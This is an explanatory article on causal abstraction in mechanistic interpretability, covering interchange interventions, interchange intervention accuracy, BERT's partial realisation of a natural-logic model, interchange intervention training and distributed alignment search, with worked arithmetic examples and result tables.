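# Testing whether human-readable causal models describe what trained neural networks compute

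## What it takes for a causal model to describe a network

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a short, human-readable account of a computation is true of a trained neural network. A researcher writes the account as a small causal model, proposes which parts of the network correspond to which variables in the model, and then changes those parts while the network runs. The account passes the test if the network's outputs change as the causal model predicts. The framework belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of which algorithms neural networks have learned.

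Anyone who has a network's files can read every number in it and recompute every step. But *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), the fullest statement of the theory, compares a modern network to the weather or an economy, where many small quantities interact and a complete list of them explains very little. Unlike with the weather, an experimenter can set any quantity inside a network to an exact value and run the network again.

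The question matters to anyone who wants to monitor or steer an AI system using a concept people care about, such as whether an action harms someone. A large network's internal model of the world may be far more detailed than the human one, so they have to locate the concept inside the network or learn that nothing there corresponds to it.

### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the result on. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. A layer's activation is the list of numbers it outputs for a particular input, and each number belongs to one neuron.

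Most language models are transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running activation vector, called the residual stream, for each token. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares the residual stream to a memory that every layer can read from and write to. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, each work on a small subspace of the stream, meaning a limited set of directions in the space of possible activations. These directions need not line up with individual neurons, so a piece of information at one token, after one layer, can be spread across hundreds of neurons that also take part in other computations.

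### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the variables it depends on. An intervention replaces one variable's rule with a fixed value and keeps the other rules the same. This changes the variables that depend on it but not the ones it depends on, so interventions can separate causes from correlates. For example, a barometer's needle usually matches the weather, but forcing the needle to "storm" does not change the weather.

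A neural network also fits this definition. Its neurons are the variables, and its weights determine the rules. Whether a human-readable account describes the network therefore depends on how a causal model with a handful of variables (the high-level model) relates to one with thousands or billions.

### A network that adds three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the test with a network that takes three whole numbers x, y and z, each from 0 to 9, and returns their sum. Correct answers don't show how the network computes the sum. A person might add the first two numbers and then add the third, which gives a high-level model with one intermediate variable: S = x + y, and output = S + z. The hypothesis is that the activations at some location L in the network have the same causal role as S.

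Suppose the base input, which the network will process, is (1, 2, 3), and the source input, which supplies the replacement value, is (4, 5, 6). Without intervention, the network returns 6 for the base and 15 for the source. In the high-level model, S is 4 + 5 = 9 on the source. Setting S to 9 while the model processes the base gives 9 + 3 = 12, which neither input produces by itself.

The experimenter then does the same to the network. She runs it on the source and records the activation at L, runs it on the base, overwrites L with the recorded activation, and lets the remaining layers finish. This operation is an interchange intervention. The output could come out in several ways:

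- An output of 6 means that the swap made no difference. The later layers do not use what L holds, or they have the same information from elsewhere.
- With 9, exactly one of the three source numbers came through.
- An output of 15 means that L carries all three numbers, or their total, so that the rest of the network takes nothing from the base.
- If the output is 12, the hypothesis has made a correct prediction.
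- Some other number, such as 11, fits no account on which L carries a whole subset of the inputs. The swap has probably broken a computation that does not divide up at L.

A result of 12 doesn't distinguish a location that carries x and y from one that carries x and z, or y and z, because every source number here is 3 larger than its counterpart in the base. A source of (2, 4, 7) would distinguish them, because its numbers differ from those in the base by 1, 2 and 4, and every combination of these differences has a different sum.

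| What location L carries | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| x only | 9 | 7 |
| y only | 9 | 8 |
| z only | 9 | 10 |
| x and y | 12 | 9 |
| x and z | 12 | 11 |
| y and z | 12 | 12 |
| x, y and z | 15 | 13 |

A base and a source that make rival high-level models predict different outputs form a counterfactual pair.

No pair of inputs can distinguish a location L that holds the sum x + y from one that holds x and y separately, because swapping the whole location transfers x and y together. The high-level model is true of both networks, since it specifies only that L affects the output through x + y. To learn more, a researcher has to write a more detailed model and swap half of L at a time.

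### The exact definition

One successful swap concerns only one variable and one pair of inputs. The full relation between the two models is constructive abstraction, a concept borrowed from earlier work by Beckers and Halpern. It starts from an alignment map (unrelated to aligning AI with human values). The map assigns each high-level variable its own group of neurons, with no overlap between groups, and may leave some neurons unassigned. It also specifies how each group's activations translate into values of its variable.

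Write $\mathcal{L}$ for the network and $\mathcal{H}$ for the high-level model. Let $\tau$ translate a complete state of the network into a state of the high-level model, and let $\omega$ translate interventions on the one into interventions on the other. Then $\mathcal{H}$ is a constructive abstraction of $\mathcal{L}$ if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

$$\tau(\mathcal{L}_i) = \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$$

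where the subscript marks the state that a model reaches after the intervention. On the left, the experimenter intervenes on the network, lets it run, and translates the result. On the right, she translates the intervention first and carries it out on the high-level model. Both routes have to end in the same place every time. For the addition network, the left-hand route overwrites L and reads off 12, and the right-hand route sets S to 9 and adds 3.

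The relation allows the high-level model to omit much of the network's detail. Geiger and colleagues show that any alignment map breaks down into three kinds of simplification: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and treating different values of a variable as the same. For example, S = x + y can be the right description of L even if every neuron in L receives some input from z and the activation at L correlates with z, as long as nothing later in the network uses that information about z.

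Under this definition, the abstraction would fail for the location L if L held the product of x and y. The inputs (2, 6) and (3, 4) would then both produce the activation 12, although their sums are 8 and 7, and no translation could map one activation to two values of S.

In practice the translation covers only activations that some input produces. A random vector written into L has no counterpart in the high-level model, so that model does not predict its effect. The replacement values therefore come from a second input. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) likewise suggests that, for neural networks, it may be more natural to study interventions limited to values that arise in the model.

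### A graded score

Trained networks almost never satisfy the equation for every input, because they make mistakes on the task and training does not reward them for matching any proposed algorithm exactly. The theory therefore includes approximate abstraction, which measures how closely the two routes agree. It requires a score for the agreement after a single intervention, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that summarises the scores.

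The usual version is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. Each swap scores 1 if the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction and 0 if it does not, and IIA is the average. For N pairs of a base b and a source s,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(b,s)} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{network}_{L \leftarrow L(s)}(b) = \text{model}_{S \leftarrow S(s)}(b)\right]$$

If the source and base are the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy on the task. Pairs for which the high-level model predicts no change in the output are also a weak test, because a location that the network ignores will pass. The meaning of a 70% score therefore depends on how many such pairs the experimenter included.

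Even an IIA of 100% does not show that a network meets the definition. The definition covers all inputs, but an experiment may test only a sample. Three digits give 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs, which a computer can test in full, but the number of possible sentences is unlimited. If every source in the sample happened to add the same amount to x, y and z, three different hypotheses about L would each score 100%. IIA also compares only final outputs, whereas the definition requires the intermediate variables to agree as well, under interventions on every variable, including several at once. The 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues proves the exact relation for addition, but for a tiny network whose weights were written by hand. For networks that have learned their weights, a high IIA supports the proposed match on the pairs tested but does not by itself establish an abstraction,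 as Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) say in *PLOT*.

The gap has practical consequences. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to judge statements of the form "(A and B) or C", where each of the three parts is true half the time. The network reached 99.7% accuracy. They then tested a deliberately crude hypothesis, that an activation in layer 7, some tokens before the end of the text, already held the truth value of the whole statement. This hypothesis had an IIA of about 78%.

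A number like that depends on which inputs the experimenter pairs, so it doesn't show that the hypothesis is mostly right. Li and colleagues sorted the inputs by which ones they could successfully swap with one another, and found that the successes came mainly from inputs on which A and B were not both true. On those inputs, the whole statement is true exactly when C is, so an activation that tracks only C looks the same as one that tracks the final answer. An experimenter who had drawn all her pairs from those inputs would have seen a near-perfect score for a false hypothesis.

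### Why reading a variable off the activations is not enough

An easier method is to check only whether the activations contain the variable. Researchers do this with a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict a variable (the part of speech of a word, for instance) from a network's activations at some location. High accuracy shows that the information is present there, but not whether the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments could recover the word from the ripples, even though the pond makes no use of it.

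The 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues illustrates this worry with a network small enough to check by hand. The network adds x, y and z using three hidden neurons. The first computes x + y, the second computes x + y + z, and the third copies z. The output is a weighted sum of the three, with weights 0, 1 and 0.

The first and third neurons have output weights of zero, so the network would give the same answers without them. Yet a probe recovers x + y perfectly from the first neuron, and another recovers z perfectly from the third, so the probes together seem to confirm the whole high-level model. An interchange intervention shows that the network doesn't use the first neuron's value. If we replace the neuron's value on (1, 2, 3) with its value on (4, 5, 6), the output stays at 6, but it would change to 12 if the hypothesis were correct.

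Finding information in a network's activations with a probe does not establish that the network uses it, but probes can still help researchers choose where to intervene. Some researchers change activations along the directions a probe has found and observe the effect on the network's behaviour, which is called causal probing.

Methods that score each neuron's importance are limited in a different way because they don't show what a neuron represents. The same paper describes a network that adds four numbers by summing the first two in one neuron and the last two in another. On the input (3, 4, 5, 2), each neuron holds 7 and contributes 7 to the answer. Integrated gradients, a standard importance measure, correctly gives both neurons the same score, but the score doesn't show that one neuron depends only on the first two numbers and the other only on the last two.

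### The choices behind every test

The result of an interchange experiment depends on decisions the experimenter makes before the first swap, and most disputes over results are about one of those decisions.

The researcher has to write the high-level model, and the test can only compare models that someone has proposed. A low score may therefore mean that the network solves the task in a way nobody has thought of. It may also mean that the proposed model is broadly right but has variables at the wrong level of detail, as with the truth value of the whole statement in the GPT-2 example.

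She also has to choose a layer, a token, and whether to swap the whole activation there or only part of it. If she swaps too much, she copies all the information about the source, and the addition network returns 15. If she swaps too little, she fails to transfer the variable. The candidates range from single neurons to entire layers, and include subspaces that an algorithm finds by training, as in distributed alignment search (DAS). As part of the same choice, she has to decide how complicated a translation to allow, since a sufficiently flexible one can make almost any network appear to match. Searching many places and reporting the best also makes a high score by chance more likely, so Chang and colleagues use one set of pairs to find candidate places, another to tune the intervention, and a third to compute the score.

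Finally, she chooses the counterfactual pairs. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that a dataset of such pairs supplies two separate things: a source for each base, and the answer the swap should produce, which is taken directly from the high-level model.

A standard demonstration in language models, which Millière and Buckner describe, shows why the choice of base and source matters. Suppose the base is "The capital of Germany is" and the source is "The capital of France is". If swapping some component makes the model answer "Paris", that component matters for the answer, but it might carry either the country or the finished answer, "Paris". Changing the base to "The language spoken in Germany is" and keeping the same source distinguishes the two possibilities. A component that carries the country should now produce "French", while one that carries the finished answer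 should still produce "Paris".

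## Logical inference in BERT

In the 2021 paper that introduced the addition example, Geiger and colleagues also applied the whole procedure to a language task using BERT. Google released BERT, a 12-layer transformer, in 2018, and researchers mostly used it to classify text. Geiger, Richardson and Potts had introduced interchange interventions a year before the 2021 study, which combined them with the formal definition of abstraction. BERT is tiny compared with current language models, and researchers have since found better ways to search a network for a variable, but most later studies keep the same basic design.

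### A task that comes with a causal model

The task was natural language inference, in which the network classifies whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). The sentences came from Multiply Quantified NLI (MQNLI), a dataset that a program generates from a template. Each sentence has slots for the subject's quantifier (such as "every", "no" or "not every"), adjective and noun, then a negation, an adverb and a verb, and finally the object's quantifier, adjective and noun. Some slots can be empty, and a padding symbol fills these so that every position in the premise lines up with one in the hypothesis.

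A known procedure produced the labels in MQNLI, so a researcher can use that procedure as the high-level model. For most language tasks, nobody can write down a procedure that gives the right answers, and the researcher has to guess at a model. The MQNLI procedure follows natural logic, a system for reasoning about sentences word by word without first translating them into formal notation. It compares the premise and hypothesis at each position and then combines the comparisons up a tree. Each node of the tree is a variable whose value is the logical relation between a phrase in the premise and the matching phrase in the hypothesis.

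Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give the example "every baker happily eats some stale bread" and "some angry baker does not eat some bread". The main steps go like this:

| Node | Premise | Hypothesis | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object noun phrase | stale bread | bread | premise phrase entails hypothesis phrase |
| Verb phrase | happily eats | eat | premise phrase entails hypothesis phrase |
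| Quantified object phrase | happily eats some stale bread | eat some bread | premise phrase entails hypothesis phrase |
| Negated phrase | happily eats some stale bread | does not eat some bread | the two exclude each other |
| Subject noun phrase | baker | angry baker | hypothesis phrase entails premise phrase |
| Whole sentence | every baker ... | some angry baker ... | contradiction |

The negation applies to the whole phrase below it, so "does not eat some bread" means "eats no bread".

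An interchange intervention on the causal model replaces the relation at one node. Suppose the source is a sentence pair whose object noun phrases are "idea" in the premise and "odd idea" in the hypothesis. The hypothesis has the narrower phrase, so the relation is the reverse of the one between "stale bread" and "bread". If we copy only this relation into the object noun phrase node of the baker example, the causal model behaves as if the premise mentioned bread and the hypothesis mentioned stale bread. Both sentences could then be true, so the label changes from contradiction to neutral. If some location in BERT has the same causal role as this node, copying its activation from the source into the baker example should also make BERT answer "neutral".

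### Accuracy on the hard split

Geiger and colleagues used the dataset's hardest split between training and test examples, in which the training set is provably the smallest that would let a simple symbolic model solve the test set perfectly. BERT got 88.5% of the test examples right. A bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), an older design that reads the text one word at a time in both directions, got 46.3%, although it had scored 99.4% on its training examples. A network from earlier work with the tree built into its architecture got 80.2%.

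BERT had learned from a large amount of ordinary text before its training on MQNLI. Without that pretraining, it reached only about 49%. A natural explanation for the pretrained model's success is that it learned something like the tree, and interchange interventions could test this.

BERT's training examples included matching phrases as well as whole sentences, each labelled with the correct relation, so it was trained on the right answer for every kind of node in the tree. The training did not require BERT to compute those relations as intermediate steps when answering about a whole sentence. Even so, the result is weaker evidence that networks learn such structure without help than the same result would be from a network trained only on whole sentences.

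### Searching for each node

The study tested the tree one node at a time. For each node, the researchers wrote a smaller high-level model with a single intermediate variable. This model computes the relation at that node from the words below it, then computes the final label from that relation and the remaining words.

They then searched for the variable by brute force. Each candidate location was the entire activation vector at one token after one layer. Trying every location for every node would have taken too long, so they mostly tried the tokens that the node covers, along with the special tokens that mark the start of the text and the ends of the sentences. For the object noun phrase, the adjective and noun in each sentence alone give 48 locations. At each location they ran a million swaps, one for every ordered pair of 1,000 examples that the network had labelled correctly, and they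 reported the best location for each node.

They looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap between two members, in either direction, produced the output that the high-level model predicted, and used the group's size as their score instead of IIA. Within such a group, the abstraction holds without exception for the variable being tested. They also required at least one swap in the group to change the high-level model's answer, which rules out locations that have no effect on the network's output. The table gives this size for each node as a percentage of the 1,000 examples.

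| Node | BiLSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Subject quantifier | 0.7 | 13.1 |
| Subject adjective | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| Subject noun | 1.2 | 5.5 |
| Subject noun phrase | 1.0 | 6.7 |
| Negation | 0.7 | 21.4 |
| Adverb | 1.4 | 7.9 |
| Verb | 0.4 | 11.4 |
| Verb phrase | 0.4 | 11.4 |
| Object quantifier | 0.9 | 7.3 |
| Object adjective | 0.9 | 14.1 |
| Object noun | 0.7 | 8.8 |
| Object noun phrase | 0.7 | 38.3 |
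| Negated phrase | 0.9 | 11.8 |

### What "partially realizes" means

Geiger and colleagues conclude that BERT "partially realizes" the structure of the natural logic model. Most of the evidence comes from the model's object noun phrase node. The best location for this node was the vector at the premise's object adjective after layer 4, where they found a group of 383 examples. On those inputs, BERT compares the two object noun phrases there and uses the result to reach its answer. The BiLSTM's largest group for the same node had 7 examples.

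The other nodes in the tree scored much lower. Negation reached 21.4%, and none of the rest exceeded 14.1%. The negated phrase, one step below the final answer, reached only 11.8%. Each figure comes from a separate test with its own location and group of examples, so the results don't show that BERT computes several nodes in sequence on the same input. They support one step of the procedure on a little over a third of the inputs, and other steps on fewer. They don't identify what BERT does on the remaining inputs, all of which it answered correctly.

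These percentages are hard to compare with an IIA. The score is stricter in one way, because a single failed swap can exclude an example from a group. A group of 383 accounts for only about 15% of the million ordered pairs, and many pairs outside it may also have succeeded. But the score is more lenient in that only one swap in the group has to change the answer, so a large group could consist mostly of weak pairs, for which the high-level model predicts no change. The tiny groups in the BiLSTM suggest that large ones do not easily arise by accident, at least in that network.

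The researchers also tried rival models that add a word to the comparison or leave words out. If the object noun phrase really is the variable at that location, these rivals should do worse, and all of them did, but by very different amounts:

| High-level model | Largest group in BERT (%) |
|---|---|
| Object noun phrase, as in the tree | 38.3 |
| With the premise's subject noun added | 37.2 |
| With the premise's verb added | 35.6 |
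| Without the premise's object noun | 33.8 |
| Without either object noun | 14.1 |
| With the hypothesis's verb added | 13.4 |
| Without either object adjective | 8.8 |

The test clearly rejects a variable that ignores the adjectives. It barely separates the proposed variable from one that also includes the premise's subject noun, with a difference of only 11 examples in 1,000. The vector may therefore encode somewhat more information than the comparison of the two object phrases.

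The researchers trained probes to read the relation between the object noun phrases from BERT's activations. The probes succeeded at nearly every location tested, even after a correction for what a probe can learn by itself, but swaps showed that BERT uses the relation at only a few of those locations.

### What a failed search leaves open

A low score in this study has several possible explanations. For the subject noun phrase, which scored 6.7%, BERT may not compare the subject phrases at all, or it may compare them at a token that the search left out. The comparison could also be spread over several tokens, so that a swap moved only part of it, or it could share a vector with other information that BERT needs from the base input, so that a swap replaced that information too.

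A high score is less affected by this problem, because a successful swap is evidence about the location where it was made, even if many other locations were not tested. However, the highest score among dozens of locations may be partly due to chance.

The obvious remedy is to swap only parts of a vector, but a BERT vector has 768 numbers, which gives $2^{768}$ possible sets of neurons at a single location, too many to search by brute force. Distributed alignment search instead uses gradient descent to find the right subspace. Researchers later applied it to BERT's judgements about whether one word entails another.

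### Training a network to match the model

A researcher can also avoid the search by choosing a location in advance and training the network to put the variable there. This is interchange intervention training, the subject of the 2022 paper, which its authors first circulated in late 2021. During training, the computer performs an interchange intervention on the network and the matching one on the high-level model. It then treats the high-level model's output as the correct answer and adjusts the network's weights to bring the two outputs closer. For a variable S and a chosen location L, the training minimises

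$$\sum_{(b,s)} \text{Loss}\left(\text{model}_{S \leftarrow S(s)}(b),\ \text{network}_{L \leftarrow L(s)}(b)\right)$$

over pairs of a base b and a source s. The adjustment affects how the network processes both inputs, since the swapped-in activation comes from the source. Geiger and colleagues prove that if this loss reaches zero on all pairs, the high-level model is an abstraction of the network.

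They illustrate the method with a network that computes "a and b", where true is 1 and false is 0. It has two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = 0.45a + 0.05b, \qquad h_2 = 0.05a + 0.5b$$

The output is true if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1. This network gives the right answer on all four inputs. In the proposed high-level model, $h_1$ stands for a and $h_2$ stands for b. We can test this with (false, true) as the base and (true, false) as the source, replacing the base's $h_1$ with the source's. In the high-level model, a and b are now both true, so it predicts "true". In the network, $h_1$ is 0.45 and $h_2$ is still 0.5, which add up to 0.95, so it returns "false".

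The mismatch arises because each neuron also receives a little of the other input. When both inputs are true, these small contributions raise the total from 0.95 to 1.05, just over the threshold of 1. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, for an IIA of 81.25%. One step of interchange intervention training raises the IIA to 100% without changing the network's ordinary answers.

Geiger and colleagues then returned to MQNLI and BERT, this time training on whole sentences only. They chose the quantified object phrase as the variable and assigned it to the vector at the premise's verb, a token that the 2021 search had not covered for this node. At layer 6 or later, task accuracy and IIA were both close to 100%. Accuracy was lower at earlier layers.

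For comparison, the researchers trained BERT on extra examples made by moving the quantified verb phrase from one sentence pair into another and relabelling the result. This network also answered almost perfectly, but its IIA at the chosen locations was very low. So two copies of BERT can solve the same task equally well even if only one has the variable at the locations tested. The other may compute it elsewhere or solve the task without it.

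Success with interchange intervention training shows that BERT can implement the natural logic step, but not that it would do so without this training. The researchers chose the variable and the location, and the training penalised the network whenever the two didn't match. To learn what ordinary training produces, they would have to test a network trained without this penalty.

The 2022 paper includes such a network in its comparisons, on an image task. Each input is a grid of four handwritten digits, and the digit at the top left determines which of the other three the network should report. The high-level model has one variable for each digit. After ordinary training, the image network ResNet18 answered 99.1% of the training examples correctly and had an IIA of 88.8% on them, even though it wasn't trained to match the high-level model. The researchers attribute this to ResNet18's design,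 which keeps information from each part of an image separate in the early layers.

The test images had digits in positions where they had never appeared during training. The same network got every answer wrong on these images, and its IIA fell to 20.6%. Interchange intervention training raised the accuracy to about 94% and the IIA to about 95%. This training did not always generalize so well. When a network had to guide an agent across a grid, the IIA was only about 5% for targets in a direction left out of the training examples.

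## Distributed alignment search and equality judgements in small networks

Unlike interchange intervention training, distributed alignment search (DAS) keeps a network's weights fixed and adjusts the alignment map, so researchers can use it on networks that were not trained to match a causal model. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced DAS in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* because brute-force searches like the one used on BERT are slow and assume that each high-level variable has its own group of neurons.

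### A network rotated by 20 degrees

A network that computes "p and q", where true is 1 and false is 0, shows how the assumption about neurons can fail. It has two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q$$

The output is $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$, and a positive value means "true". Only the input (1, 1) gives a positive value, 0.08, so the network is always right. The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the hidden layer rotates the point (p, q) by 20 degrees around the origin.

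Suppose the high-level model has one variable for p and one for q, which we match with $h_1$ and $h_2$. We take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and copy p from the source. Both p and q are now true in the high-level model, so it predicts "true". The table shows what the network does when we swap neuron $h_1$, with and without first undoing the rotation.

| | Swap neuron $h_1$ | Undo the rotation, then swap |
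|---|---|---|
| Base | (−0.34, 0.94) | (0, 1) |
| Source | (0.60, 1.28) | (1, 1) |
| Base after the swap | (0.60, 0.94) | (1, 1) |
| The same, as neuron values | (0.60, 0.94) | (0.60, 1.28) |
| Output | −0.26 | 0.08 |
| Answer | false | true |

The network represents p and q separately, but each lies along a direction that combines both neurons, so swapping $h_1$ moves most of p and some of q. Of the 32 possible single-neuron swaps, 30 still give the predicted answer, an IIA of about 94%. Once we undo the rotation, all 32 swaps give the predicted answer. An experimenter who tested only individual neurons would have rejected an exact match because of her choice of coordinates.

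The right rotation is easy to work out here because the hidden layer only performs a rotation, but in a trained network the experimenter has to search for it.

### How the search works

DAS finds the rotation by gradient descent:

1. Choose a layer (and a token, if the network is a transformer), and choose how many dimensions k each high-level variable should get.
2. Start with a random orthogonal matrix R, which can rotate or reflect vectors but cannot stretch them. Multiply the base and source activations by R. The first k of the new coordinates stand for one variable, the next k for another, and any that remain stand for nothing.
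3. Overwrite the base's coordinates for the variable with the source's.
4. Multiply by the inverse of R to get back to neuron values, and let the remaining layers finish.
5. Compare the network's output with the high-level model's prediction for the same swap, and adjust R to bring the two closer.
6. After many such adjustments, measure the IIA on pairs that played no part in them.

For a base b, a source s and a single variable, the activation that goes back into the network is

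$$h' = R^{-1}\left(P_0 R\,h(b) + P_1 R\,h(s)\right)$$

where $h(b)$ and $h(s)$ are the layer's activations on the two inputs. $P_1$ keeps the k coordinates that stand for the variable and sets the others to zero, and $P_0$ does the opposite. With two variables, the experimenter can take each from a different source, which adds another term to the sum. The search then minimises

$$\sum_{(b,s)} \text{Loss}\left(\text{model}_{S \leftarrow S(s)}(b),\ \text{network}_{h \leftarrow h'}(b)\right)$$

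The loss is cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives a low probability to the predicted answer. Interchange intervention training has the same kind of objective, but here gradient descent changes only R, so the network can't learn the high-level model during the search. R can still overfit the training pairs, so the last step needs new pairs.

An orthogonal matrix is easy to invert, and it keeps the subspaces for different variables at right angles, so swapping the values in one leaves the others unchanged. It also restricts the search to variables that lie in linear subspaces. Geiger and colleagues acknowledged that a variable on a curved surface would need a non-linear map, which they expected to be hard to find and seldom necessary.

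Gradient descent does not settle every choice in DAS. Laird (2024) notes in *Distributed Alignment Search* that the experimenter has to find the right k by trying different values, though a later version of the method learns it. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *HyperDAS* that DAS also assumes the experimenter can feasibly try every candidate layer and token. Rotating everything at once is impractical because it takes too many parameters. A rotation of 512 numbers needs about 260,000 parameters, but one that covers all of BERT's tokens at a single layer needs about 15 billion.

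Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that DAS also leaves part of the alignment map unspecified. It does not provide a rule for translating an activation in the subspace into a value of the variable, such as "equal" or "unequal".

### Testing for equality

The first experiment used a task that psychologists have long used to study reasoning about relations. The input is four objects, w, x, y and z, and the answer is "true" if both pairs contain matching objects or neither does:

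$$(w = x) = (y = z)$$

So AABB and ABCD are true, while ABCC and BBCD are false. The obvious high-level model compares w with x and y with z, then compares the two results.

Geiger's tutorial *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)* gives an example of a swap in this model. The base is BBCD and the source is ABCC, and the answer to both is "false". The left pair matches in the base but not in the source. If we copy the result for the left pair from the source into the base, neither pair counts as matching, so the answer becomes "true". A network can't get this right by repeating its answer to either input.

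The tutorial also includes a hand-built network that solves the task. For two numbers a and b, one neuron computes a − b and another computes b − a, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. Both neurons are zero only when a and b are equal. Four neurons in the first layer do this for the left pair of objects and four others for the right pair, and swapping either group gave the predicted answer in all 2,048 tests. But nothing in ordinary training favors keeping the two comparisons in separate neurons.

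Geiger and colleagues trained networks with three layers of 16 or 32 neurons. Each object was a list of random numbers, and the test examples used objects that had not appeared in training. The networks got every example right. The researchers then compared three high-level models:

- **Both relations:** one variable for whether w equals x, and another for whether y equals z.
- **Left relation:** a single variable for whether w equals x.
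- **First object:** a single variable that holds w itself, with all the comparisons left to the final step.

All three models solve the task perfectly, so only interventions can distinguish them. The pairs are balanced between the two answers, so chance is about 50%. The table gives the IIA in percent for the network with 16 neurons per layer.

| High-level model | Dimensions per variable | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
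|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both relations | 1 | 88 | 51 | 50 |
| Both relations | 2 | 97 | 54 | 50 |
| Both relations | 8 | 100 | 57 | 50 |
| Left relation | 8 | 90 | 56 | 50 |
| First object | 8 | 52 | 53 | 51 |

In layer 1, one direction per relation was enough to score 88%, and eight per relation gave a perfect score. The larger network reached 99%. The first-object model stayed close to chance at every size.

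These figures come from the pairs that trained the rotation, and each is the best of three runs, so they could be somewhat too high. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment and scored it on 10,000 new pairs for each high-level model. With orthogonal matrices, they again found that both models based on equality scored much lower by the third layer and that the first-object model stayed near 50%. When they allowed non-linear maps, the drop across layers disappeared.

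The scores may fall in the later layers because the network gradually combines the two relations. Once an activation holds only the final answer, no swap can change the left relation without changing the right one. But the later layers could still encode the relations in a form that no rotation can isolate, and the scores do not distinguish these explanations.

### Comparison with groups of neurons

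Geiger and colleagues also ran a brute-force search over windows of neighbouring neurons. For both relations in layer 1, the best window reached only 60%. They then rounded the rotation DAS had found to the nearest assignment of whole neurons, which reached 73%.

The rounded version also uses whole neurons, so 60% was not the best result possible with whole neurons. The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect a variable to occupy neighbouring ones. The researchers estimated that trying every choice of 16 neurons out of 32 would take about 19 years. DAS took just over eight minutes. Sutter and colleagues used a better search, which added neurons one at a time according to how much each improved the match, but it still generally did worse than a rotation.

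DAS can also fail to find the best subspace. In layer 3, the brute-force search reached 57% for the left relation and DAS only about 50%, even though every group of neurons is also a subspace that DAS could have found. The 90% for the left relation in the table is probably another such failure. If each relation has an eight-dimensional subspace that works perfectly, the search for the left relation alone should have been able to find the one for that relation. A low score may therefore mean that gradient descent got stuck.

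The opposite worry is that such a flexible search could succeed even when the network doesn't implement the causal model. To check this, Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks whose random weights gave chance accuracy on the task. The search could not raise the IIA in small networks. It could raise it when the hidden layer had orders of magnitude more neurons than the 16 numbers in the input, because a large random layer contains more accidental structure to exploit. The perfect score with 16 neurons is therefore unlikely to be an accident of the search, but a similar score in a very wide layer would be less convincing without the same check.

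### Entailment between words in BERT

The second experiment applied DAS to BERT, which the researchers had fine-tuned on sentence pairs that differ in a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", because a taxi is a kind of car. Negation reverses the direction of entailment, so if people are not playing sitars, it doesn't follow that they are not playing instruments.

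The high-level model has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the premise's word entails the hypothesis's word. It returns the relation between the words, reversed if there is a negation. The researchers compared it with a model that has only the word-relation variable and another that has only a variable for the identity of one of the two words. They searched the special token at the start of the text because BERT's final answer depends on that token's vector in the last layer. The table gives the IIA in percent with 256 dimensions per variable.

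| High-level model | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation and word relation | 67 | 100 | 86 |
| Word relation only | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| Identity of one word | 88 | 96 | 88 |

At layer 9, 256 of the 768 directions carry the word relation and another 256 carry negation. Rounding the rotations to whole neurons lowered every model's score to about 50%. The paper's brute-force figures for this task match those for the equality task to every digit, which looks like a copying error, so they aren't useful for the comparison.

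The word-identity model scores as high as 96%, which is surprising because its counterpart in the equality task, the model that held the first object, did no better than chance. BERT's supposed variable for the word relation might therefore contain the words themselves.

### Splitting a variable into parts

A perfect IIA cannot show whether BERT has already computed at layer 9 that "taxi" entails "car", or stores both words there and compares them later. For the same reason, swapping the whole of L in the addition example could not distinguish a sum from its two parts.

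Geiger and colleagues therefore froze the rotation that DAS had found for the relation and trained a second rotation within the subspace, looking for a part half the size that held just one of the inputs. They then swapped only that part.

For the equality network, suppose the base input is ABCD and the source input is BECD. If the subspace holds the first object, replacing its value with the one from the source should make the network behave as if the input were BBCD, and the answer should change from "true" to "false". If the subspace holds only whether the left pair matches, the answer should stay "true", because the left pair doesn't match in either input.

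The results for the two networks were very different:

| Network | What the half-sized part should hold | IIA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Equality network, layer 1 | First object | 50–51 |
| BERT, layer 9 | One of the two words | 97–98 |

Geiger and colleagues conclude from this that the equality network computes an abstract relation and "truly implements a symbolic, tree-structured algorithm". The apparent word relation in BERT was what they call a "data structure" that holds two words.

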